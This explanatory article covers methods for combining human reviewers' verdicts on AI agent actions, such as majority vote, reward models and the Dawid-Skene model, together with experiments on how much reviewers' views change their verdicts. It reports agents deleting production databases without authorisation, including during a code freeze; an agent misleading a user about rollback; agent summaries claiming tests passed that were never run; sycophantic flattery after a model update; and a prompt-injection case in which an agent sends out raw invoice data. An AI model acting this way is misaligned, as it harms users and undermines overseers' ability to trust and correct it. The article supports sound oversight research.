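# How to combine human verdicts on an AI system's action when the reviewers saw different information

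## What is being combined, and why do reviewers disagree?

Developers of AI systems ask people to judge what those systems do, and use the judgments to train new models, test finished ones, and investigate failures. Any one reviewer may be careless or mistaken, so developers usually ask several people about the same action and combine their answers. A *verdict* is one reviewer's judgment of an action, such as "acceptable" or "harmful", or their preference between two actions. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns several verdicts into a single label or probability. Combining verdicts is simplest when every reviewer can take in the whole item, such as a sentence or a photograph. But an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task by running commands and using software, may leave a record hundreds of steps long, and reviewers often see different parts of it.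 The part a reviewer saw is that reviewer's *view*.

### The deleted table

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to clean up a company's database. The agent deletes a table and reports "cleanup done". The user sees only that message and approves the action. An engineer reads the command log, notices that the table held customer data, and rejects the action. A manager has the ticket that authorised the deletion and a record of the backup, and approves it.

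The tally is two to one for approval, but the user saw only "cleanup done" and would have approved whatever the agent had deleted, because the message would have been the same. His verdict is therefore no evidence about the table. The remaining approval and rejection hardly conflict. The engineer is right that customer data was deleted, and the manager is right that someone had authorised the deletion and that a copy existed. A person who saw the log, the ticket and the backup record would probably approve. If the manager were replaced by a second user who also saw only "cleanup done", the tally would still be two to one for approval, but the only reviewer who had looked at the deletion would think it was wrong.

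More information can also reverse a reviewer's verdict more than once. A reviewer who starts with the message approves, then rejects after reading the log, then approves again after seeing the ticket and the backup. If she then learns that the backup is three weeks old, so every order since then is lost, she should reject after all. She may feel quite sure at each stage, so her confidence is a poor guide to what the next document contains.

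In a similar real incident in April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that kept its data with the cloud host Railway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway first said it could recover neither the database nor any backup, then restored the data, apparently in full. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded in a way that made the backups look unavailable, although Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, describes an earlier case at the coding platform Replit, where an agent deleted a live database during a code freeze and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin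 recovered the data by hand.

In both cases, the recovery changed how much damage the agent did, but not whether it was allowed to do what it did. Nobody had told the first agent to delete a database, and the second had broken an explicit freeze. If one reviewer judges the damage and another judges whether the action was allowed, they could give opposite verdicts and both be right, so it matters that they agree on the question before anyone counts their answers.

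### When a majority is worth trusting

*Majority vote*, the simplest aggregation rule and a common default, keeps the verdict that most reviewers gave. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes annotation teams that treat the majority answer as a "silver label", a stand-in for the truth.

Majority voting has a good mathematical justification, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. With p = 0.7, this is 0.78. For eleven such reviewers it is 0.92, and it tends to 1 as the group grows. The argument depends on each reviewer being right more often than not and on their errors being independent.

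The usual form of the second assumption is *conditional independence*: once the true label is fixed, one reviewer's error says nothing about another's. For two verdicts v₁ and v₂ and a true label t,

P(v₁, v₂ | t) = P(v₁ | t) × P(v₂ | t).

Reviewers' errors can be dependent even if the reviewers never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as evidence that all the voters share. Suppose that when an agent does something harmful, its final message mentions the harm 70% of the time, and that users reject the action if and only if they read about the harm. Each user then catches 70% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, two users would both miss a harmful action 9% of the time. Instead, they both miss it 30% of the time, and so would a hundred users, because they all miss the same actions.

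The users' errors may well be independent if we hold fixed both the true label and the message, but Condorcet's argument also requires each voter to be right more often than not, and that assumption then fails. Among harmful runs with an uninformative message, users are nearly always wrong, so adding more of them only makes a wrong majority more certain. The encyclopedia entry presents this as a general tension between the two assumptions. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it harder to believe that every voter still does better than a coin flip.

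More elaborate rules have part of the same problem. The Dawid-Skene model, a 1979 statistical method that estimates the true labels and each reviewer's error rates together, allows some reviewers to be more accurate than others but still assumes that their verdicts are independent given the true label.

### Four sources of disagreement

The engineer and the manager disagree because of their different *views*. Each has a document that the other lacks, so the sensible treatment is to pool the log, the ticket and the backup record and judge from all of them. Counting the two verdicts discards the evidence that made them differ. People who share the same view can also disagree if it leaves out information, because they guess at the rest. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey on the labelling of toxic comments online, lists this as a separate cause of disagreement. A rater who imagines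 that a comment answers an earlier toxic one may let it pass, while a rater who imagines no such context does not. In the database case, one user might assume that the agent was working on a test copy and another that it was working on the live system. Harvey and colleagues use the word "impossibility" for items whose data are not enough to settle the answer. Retraining the reviewers will not help with such items, because the necessary information is missing from the record.

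Pooling does not resolve a difference in *expertise*. Suppose a database administrator and someone who has never administered a database read the same command log, in which the agent removes a table with "archive" in its name. The second reader sees no problem, but the administrator knows that the billing system still reads from that table. The natural remedy is to weight verdicts by competence, so that the administrator's verdict counts for more on questions about databases, though not necessarily on whether the company's customers would mind. A plain majority vote can do badly here. Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that on complex tasks "true experts may be outnumbered".

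Reviewers may also apply different *standards*. Even if the engineer and the manager both see and understand everything, the engineer may hold that an agent should never delete customer data without asking first, ticket or no ticket, while the manager thinks an authorised and reversible deletion is fine. Giving them more information won't settle this. Experts disagree in this way too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing of AI for mental health, describes the disagreement among its reviewers as "framework-based and normative". Some reviewers are also simply stricter than others, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in one case study that strictness was a stable trait of individual annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in collections of human preferences between AI responses, the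 kind of data used to train chatbots, and attributed most of them to causes such as an underspecified task or a taste for one style of response.

A team can sometimes settle such a difference by agreeing on a clearer rule. Otherwise it can keep the difference and record what the reviewers split over. Averaging is a poor choice because it may produce a standard that nobody holds, such as treating the deletion as half acceptable. Some teams drop the item instead. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each sampled thought or action, and the team kept 243 of 251 items. Of the eight it discarded, four had an ambiguous scenario and four had more than one defensible label.

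The remaining source of disagreement is *error*. The engineer is tired, misreads "staging" in the log as "production", and gives the other verdict when asked again the next morning. Such errors are common. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, reports that four annotators who reviewed their own and each other's labels identified errors of their own on 188 of 500 items. Those items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rate on ordinary data is probably lower. If such errors are independent, they average out, and majority vote is a good way to average them.

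All four produce a split vote, which makes them hard to tell apart. Harvey and colleagues report that annotation managers often treat every low-agreement verdict as an error and respond by rejecting annotators' work and refusing to pay for it, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are unclear or the data insufficient. Asking the same person the same question twice would help to distinguish error from a settled difference of standards, but of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, only 56 report such a check. Agreement does not guarantee that a verdict is correct, since three users who read "cleanup done" would agree perfectly.

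### From verdicts to a trained system

A wrong label in a test misleads whoever reads the results, but a wrong label in training also shapes what the next system does. The standard way to train on human judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Reviewers choose the behaviour they prefer from each pair they are shown. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any behaviour a numerical score. They then have the AI system produce many responses, score each one, and adjust the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

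The link between scores and choices is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of behaviours a and b, the probability that a reviewer prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The probability of preferring a depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a's score is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

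Suppose the three reviewers of the database case compare the agent that deleted the table at once (a) with an agent that stopped to ask first (b). The user and the manager prefer a, and the engineer prefers b. The best fit to these three choices alone puts the probability of preferring a at two thirds, which means a reward gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) in favour of deleting at once. The gap would be the same if three fully informed people had split two to one over a matter of taste, or if one of three had clicked the wrong button. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for whatever influences a verdict but never reaches the reward model. Developers commonly merge the choices of many annotators without names, so the reviewer's identity is hidden context, and what the reviewer saw can be too.

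Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an everyday example. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it drew on, and they prove that training on such partial views can reward a system for hiding its failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user ratings conflicted with expert judgment. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' ratings as an extra training signal. In small trials before the launch, users liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. The model was markedly sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it within days and called the launch "the wrong call".

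Besides their expertise, the testers had a different view of the model, from long sessions with it, and a different standard, the company's written specification of how its models should behave. They did not identify sycophancy, and their explicit worry was about tone and style. The case is a reason not to let the larger group win by default, but it is weaker support for letting experts win by default.

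Paid annotators and incident reviewers may also disagree about a long agent run when they all have the whole record. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, gave computer-science graduate students the full logs of failed runs, which averaged 156 steps, and asked which participant in the workflow was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred. Where two people had annotated the same run, they named the same participant 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Few people read 156 steps with equal attention, so reviewers with the same file may in effect have seen different information, but the figures cannot separate that from differences in skill or mistakes.

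In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, two reviewers with backgrounds in agent safety agreed on 210 of 216 runs when judging each as safe or unsafe, using criteria written for each case. The two results are not directly comparable, because reviewers are much more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no question than on the choice of one step among a hundred or more. But the case-specific criteria probably also left less room for the reviewers to apply different standards.

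A majority vote sometimes produces no verdict. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each picked the critical mistake in 110 failed attempts at programming tasks, and on 24 of them no two people picked the same step. The benchmark keeps only the other 86, so testing an aggregation rule on it shows how the rule performs on runs where people found it easier to agree. A company whose agent has deleted a customer's table needs a verdict on that run even if its reviewers all disagree.

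## How much do verdicts change with what the reviewer saw?

To measure how much verdicts depend on what reviewers see, researchers show different people different parts of the record of the same action and compare their verdicts. They have done this with police video, online comments and chatbot answers, and in 2026 several teams did it with the work of AI agents.

### Approving an agent's next step

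Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows this tool and this recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

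Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions. A quarter of the volunteers saw a short description of the proposed action. Another quarter also saw the exact details of the command, such as the file and the recipient. The rest also saw the user's original instructions and the agent's complete event log. Half of them read the log in time order, and the other half read the same facts in an organised form, with a sentence stating the combined effect of the relevant steps.

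| View | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact command details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

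Showing reviewers the full log instead of the short description cut approvals of forbidden requests by 22.5 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by only 4.2. The extra information therefore helped reviewers tell the two kinds of request apart, rather than only making them warier. The benefit of organising the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

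Even with the full log, people approved about a third of the forbidden requests, so reviewers can have a document on the screen without taking it in. The sample was small, with 20 unpaid volunteers per view. Half of the requests were malicious, and a professional reviewer who sees one bad request in a thousand may pay less attention.

In the same counts, a fuller view mainly changes how strong the evidence from an approval is. With the short description, people rejected 54 forbidden requests and 10 harmless ones, so a rejection was 5.4 times as likely for a forbidden request. With the full log, they rejected 81 and 15, which is again a ratio of 5.4. An approval based on the short description was 0.60 times as likely for a forbidden request as for a harmless one, which is weak reassurance. With the full log, it was 0.37 times as likely. These ratios are rough because people rejected so few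 harmless requests, but they fit the case of the deleted table. The user's approval was no evidence about the table. If he had objected, it would have been because something in the message alarmed him, so his objection would have deserved attention even though he had seen so little.

### Reviewing a finished run

In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed an office task correctly. In some sessions, participants saw the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress, and the final output. In others, they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph and in 15 of 23 with it.

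The graph helped most when the error was in the structure of the work. In one task, the prompt had mixed up which articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. One participant in six noticed without the graph, and five in six with it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European. The graph raised correct verdicts only from two in six to three in six, because the mistake was in the content of a document and the graph showed only that the agent had read the document.

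Participants who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them passed the flawed CV screening because the folder held three CVs and the final sheet held three entries. Participants who compared sources, for example by reading the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, and in 6 of 10 even without the graph. Participants chose how to check, so some of the difference may be because more careful people compared sources more often. Every run in the study also contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the results can't separate better detection from greater suspicion. The harmless requests in the approval experiment help separate the two.

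Developers who come back to a coding agent often start with even less information, just the agent's summary of its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, the summaries referred to about 9% of the actions. This is probably an overestimate, because the language model that helped match claims to actions tended to give the agent too much credit.

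Any summary leaves most things out, so a low percentage is not a problem in itself. But some messages also claimed results that nothing in the log supported. One agent reported "All tests pass" in a session where it had only searched through the test files and never run them. The share of actions a message left out was also a weak warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

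A full log does not guarantee a good verdict either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web to answer questions, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second study, participants always had the complete record, along with one of three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was text with links to evidence, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the third study, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy,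 and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than users of the old interface were.

Participants in these experiments never judged a finished run from the agent's closing message alone, so the results don't measure how much worse reviewers do with only that message than with a full log. The closest substitute is the short description in the approval study, but it describes an action the agent has not yet taken.

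### Agreement within a view and between views

Teams often check the quality of verdicts by measuring how well the reviewers agree. This can mislead when all the reviewers saw the same information, as an experiment on chatbot evaluation shows. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, asked crowdworkers to rate one reply from each of 40 conversations about choosing a film. A person played the recommender system in these conversations. Some raters saw only the current exchange, others also saw three earlier messages, and others saw seven, which the experiment treated as the full history. Three people rated each reply in each condition.

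The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item. If each rater instead approves a random 90% of items, they will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa will be 0.

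Agreement between raters (kappa) on whether a reply was relevant to the user's request rose from 0.53 with no history to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Agreement on whether the reply was useful rose from 0.64 to 0.68 and then fell to 0.56. Raters judging usefulness also saw the user's next message, which gave them a strong clue even without any history. The full history sometimes contradicted that clue. For example, a reply might recommend a film that the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might then say they would watch it. Raters who knew both facts disagreed about which mattered more. Showing reviewers more information can therefore reveal differences in their standards.

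Siro and colleagues also found that the majority labels given with no history matched those given with the full history for 61% of replies on relevance, but only 15% on usefulness. With three possible usefulness ratings, labels picked at random would have matched a third of the time. Forty replies is a small sample, but agreement that far below chance suggests that seeing the history shifted the ratings systematically rather than just adding noise.

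Raters agreed more about usefulness when they saw no history (kappa 0.64) than when they saw all of it (0.56), but most of the no-history labels changed when other people read the whole conversation. Choosing ratings by kappa alone would therefore have favored the labels made with less information. The experiment had no ratings from the users themselves, so it can't establish which labels were correct. It does show that agreement among reviewers who saw the same information is poor evidence that reviewers who saw more would agree with them.

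Reviewers may also lack information about what the user wanted. For example, the best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,700 human judgments of pairs of AI answers to such vague questions. Some evaluators saw only the question and the two answers, while others also saw invented details about the user, written as follow-up questions with replies.

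For the same pairs of answers, these details raised agreement among the human evaluators, measured as the share of judgments that matched the majority, by 4.3, 5.3 and 2.7 percentage points in the three pairs of AI models tested. None of these increases was statistically significant. The evaluators who had the details also had to check each answer against them before choosing, so this procedure may have contributed to the increases.

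The paper's more striking result is that context can reverse which of two models wins. Among human evaluators, this happened only when the models also had the context and wrote new answers. GPT-4o lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash 40% to 49% without context but won 53% to 33% with it (the rest were ties). When people judged the original answers with the added context, Gemini still won, 51% to 41%. AI judges given context for the original answers changed the winner in all three pairs of models, although one pair had been nearly tied. So for human verdicts, changing only what the evaluators saw had a modest effect. One reason may be that a missing detail about the user doesn't favour either answer in advance, so evaluators who guess at it may guess differently.

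### Which way missing information pushes

In the film experiment, raters who saw none of the earlier messages judged more replies relevant and more replies useful than raters who had read them. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suggest that raters who lack the evidence to mark a reply down tend to give it the benefit of the doubt. Seeing only part of an AI system's work can therefore lead reviewers to judge it more favourably, as also happened in the approval experiment.

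Seeing more context can also make reviewers' verdicts harsher, as research on toxic comments shows. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment it answered and the title of the discussion. Context raised the share of comments labelled toxic from 4.4% to 6.4%, with nine comments gaining the label and four losing it.

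The paper reports the increase as statistically significant, but the margin is small, with nine labels changing to toxic and four changing away from it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, at least nine of the 13 would have gone towards toxic about 13% of the time. In a larger set of 20,000 comments, the toxic share was 0.6% in the half labelled without context and 1.5% in the half labelled with it. The two halves contained different comments, so comparing them can't show how any one label changed.

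*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a larger comparison by an overlapping team, had new raters judge 10,000 posts from the existing Civil Comments dataset with the preceding post in view. With that context, the share of raters who found a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6%, and stayed the same for 66.1%. The paper describes this mostly downward shift as consistent with the 2020 study, but that study's figures point the opposite way.

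Some of the 2021 imbalance may come from the design, because ten people had rated each post without context and five with it. If one person in twenty finds a post toxic, a group of ten is more likely than a group of five to include such a person. Even if context made no difference, the measured share of toxic ratings would fall for about 31% of such posts and rise for about 21%. The ratio of falls to rises approaches two to one for posts that almost nobody finds toxic. The observed ratio was about 2.5 to one, which leaves less for context to explain than the raw percentages suggest.

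The final label, toxic or not toxic, changed at about the same rate in both studies, for 5.2% of posts in the 2020 comparison and 5.3% in 2021. Neither study had a second group rate the posts without context, so some of those changes may be due only to the different raters.

What the missing context contains helps explain why the verdicts shift in opposite directions. One of the Wikipedia comments, "Great argument!", seems friendly unless the reader knows that it answers an insult. The 2021 paper cites "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile unless the reader knows that the previous post asked for the title of a film with those words in it. Missing context makes a comment look better if that context is incriminating and worse if it is exculpatory. In the deleted-table case, the user hasn't seen the log, which counts against the agent, and the engineer hasn't seen the ticket, which counts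 in its favour.

People can reach different verdicts even when they watch the same few seconds from different camera positions. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with a total of 2,119 participants. Some participants watched an incident through a camera worn by the person acting, and others watched it from a dashboard camera or a similar outside position. In the experiment with clips of real police officers breaking a car window or shooting someone, viewers of body-camera footage rated the action as less intentional, at 5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale. The standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.43 for intent, 0.63 for blame and 0.76 for recommended punishment. Across all the experiments, the correlation between camera position and judged intent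 was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.38.

Much of the effect depends on whether viewers can see the person who acts. In the sixth experiment, actors did simple, plainly deliberate things, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. Viewers rated intent at 6.40 when they saw the actor's whole body, 4.97 when they saw body camera footage that hid the actor's limbs, and 6.46 when the body camera footage showed the arms or feet. Because the acts were deliberate, the viewers who could not see the limbs were less accurate. Showing viewers a photograph of the wearer with a name did not help, and in an earlier experiment, asking them to imagine themselves in the officer's place made no difference.

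In the last experiment, people who read only a written police report rated the officer's act as less intentional than did people who also saw a video. Yet 73% of the report-only group would have indicted him for assault, compared with 49% of those who also saw body-camera footage. The result, which Turner and colleagues did not expect, means that a change in what people see can move answers to two related questions in opposite directions.

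These results apply only loosely to AI logs. The clips were silent and mostly lasted a few seconds, so viewers could take in everything on the screen, but nobody can take in everything in hundreds of log entries. An agent also has no arms that a recording could show or hide. A record could emphasize the agent's commands and stated reasons, or only the effects on the database, and the camera study makes it plausible that this would change how deliberate a deletion looks. But its participants judged people, so the idea still needs to be tested with AI agents.

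### Adding reviewers who share a view

Over many comments, the pushes towards and away from "toxic" partly cancel. For a single comment they do not, because everyone with the same view lacks the same piece of context. Suppose that each reviewer's rating of an action equals the right rating plus a shift b, which comes from the view and is the same for everyone who shares it, plus a personal error with mean zero and variance σ². If the personal errors are independent, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

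b² + σ²/n.

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. In the sixth camera experiment, hiding the limbs lowered the average rating by 1.43 points, and the standard deviation was 1.77. If the rating from the whole-body view is correct, the typical error (the square root of the expression above) is 2.3 points for one viewer and 1.5 for the average of ten, and it never falls below 1.43 no matter how many viewers are added.

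Majority voting can be even worse than averaging. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer with the short description approved a forbidden request 55% of the time. If each reviewer had that same chance of approving every forbidden request, and their errors were independent, a majority vote of three reviewers would approve one 57% of the time, and a vote of eleven 63%. The group of eleven would almost never reject a harmless request, which would offset its extra approvals of forbidden ones in a set that is half forbidden and half harmless. Eleven reviewers would be right 68% of the time on that set, the same as one.

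With the full log, a single reviewer was right 77.5% of the time, and by the same calculation eleven would be right 94% of the time. The 94% is probably too high, because some violations are harder to spot and reviewers will tend to miss the same ones. But on forbidden requests, reviewers with the full log were right more than half the time, as Condorcet's argument requires, while reviewers with the short description were right slightly less than half the time.

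## How does the Dawid-Skene model combine conflicting verdicts?

Majority voting gives careful and careless reviewers equal weight. The Dawid-Skene model instead estimates how often each reviewer errs and weights their verdicts accordingly. It makes these estimates from the verdicts alone, without an answer key.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's "true" answer. Several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different things. Some may have made mistakes, but they may also have had different information, because one asked a question the others didn't or saw the patient on a day when he remembered more.

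*Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes the data in Dawid and Skene's paper. Five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, all working from the same standard forms. One of them went through the forms three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings. The anaesthetists could differ in skill, strictness and attention, but they all had the same information about each patient.

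### From verdicts to a probability

The model starts with the *prevalence* of each label, written π_k, which is the share of items whose true label is k. Each reviewer also has a *confusion matrix*, a table giving, for each true label, the probability that the reviewer gives each possible verdict. Write θ_j(k, v) for the probability that reviewer j gives verdict v when the true label is k. If the verdicts are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label:

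P(t = k | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ π_k × θ₁(k, v₁) × … × θₙ(k, vₙ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each label is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all labels.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this formula overturns a majority. Category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and category 2 a prevalence of 0.8. Three reviewers have the following confusion matrices:

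| True category | Verdict | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The first two reviewers vote for category 1 and the third for category 2. The formula gives

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

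Dividing each by their sum gives 0.11 for category 1 and 0.89 for category 2, although two of the three reviewers chose category 1.

Before anyone votes, the odds of category 1 are 1 to 4. The first reviewer's vote multiplies them by 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9, and the second's by 0.65/0.30, or about 2.2, which makes them almost even. The third reviewer's vote then divides them by eight. This reviewer recognises 90% of category 1 items, so a vote for another category is strong evidence against category 1. Even with equal prevalences, the probability of category 1 would be only 0.34.

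The model's probability that an action is harmful also depends on the prevalence of harm. If a team fits the model on a test set where half the actions are harmful and then applies it to ordinary use, where harm is rare, the probabilities will be too high unless the team lowers the model's prevalence estimate.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In practice, the team doesn't know the confusion matrices. Dawid and Skene estimated them with *expectation-maximization*, or EM, a general method for fitting models with unobserved variables, which here are the true labels. EM starts with a guess at the labels and estimates the error rates by counting each reviewer's disagreements with that guess. It then uses those rates in the formula above to update the labels, and repeats. For the labels "harmful" and "acceptable", the steps are as follows.

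1. Start from the vote shares. If two of three reviewers called an action harmful, give it a probability of 2/3 of being harmful.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates as if those probabilities were correct. An action with probability 2/3 counts as two thirds of a harmful action and one third of an acceptable one. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful actions they catch, is the sum of the probabilities of the actions they called harmful, divided by the sum for all the actions they judged. Their *specificity*, the share of acceptable actions they approve, comes from the same calculation with one minus each probability. The prevalence of harm is the average probability.
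3. Put these estimates into the formula to get a new probability for every action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal judge ten actions.

| Number of actions | Ana | Ben | Cal | Vote share for "harmful" | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | acceptable | 0.67 | 0.94 |
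| 2 | acceptable | acceptable | harmful | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 3 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The vote shares add up to five harmful actions. Ana called five actions harmful, three that count fully and two that count for two thirds each, so her estimated sensitivity is 4⅓ out of 5, or 0.87. Ben's is the same. Cal's is 3⅔ out of 5, or 0.73. Each reviewer's specificity equals their sensitivity because the table is symmetrical. These estimates produce the last column. In the second round, the estimates for Ana and Ben rise to 0.97 and Cal's falls to 0.62. With further rounds, they approach 1 and 0.6.

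According to the final estimates, Ana and Ben never make a mistake and Cal is wrong on four actions in ten. The only evidence for this is that Ana and Ben always agreed. They may both be excellent reviewers, or they may both have read the same misleading summary. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels", which accurately describes where the error rates come from.

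The algorithm also has technical weaknesses. No round makes the observed verdicts less probable under the model, but the algorithm can settle on a local optimum. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) suggest running it from several starting points in *Learning From Crowds*. Gao and Zhou (2013) point out in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that an accuracy estimate stays at 0 or 1 once it reaches either value, so they keep the estimates slightly away from both. Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". Speed is less of a problem now, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) reports similar performance from a variant that converges much faster.

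Pullin and colleagues refitted the anaesthetists' ratings with a version of the Dawid-Skene model that adds mild prior assumptions about prevalences and error rates. The estimated prevalences of the four categories were 0.37, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.07. The anaesthetist who rated each patient three times put a category 1 patient in category 1 with probability 0.86 and in category 2 with probability 0.10. Most errors by all five anaesthetists were off by one category. For most patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 1. The third patient's category was the least certain, with a probability of 0.39 for category 1 and 0.61 for category 2.

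The estimates for rare categories are less reliable. The fit places only one of the 45 patients in category 4. Most of that category's estimated 7% prevalence comes from the prior assumptions, which in effect add three imaginary patients to each category. One patient also provides very little evidence of how each anaesthetist rates category 4 cases. Reviews of AI agents have the same problem when serious harm is rare, because there are few cases that show which reviewers catch it.

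The formula also multiplies together the three ratings from the same anaesthetist as if their errors were independent. If this anaesthetist misread a form in the same way each time, the formula would count one misreading three times.

### Biased, random and adversarial reviewers

Some reviewers pay no attention to the action they are judging. Suppose one approves a random 90% of actions. Both rows of this reviewer's confusion matrix are the same, so each verdict multiplies the scores of "harmful" and "acceptable" by the same number and has no effect on the result. Yet if 90% of the actions are acceptable, this reviewer would be right 82% of the time and might look competent.

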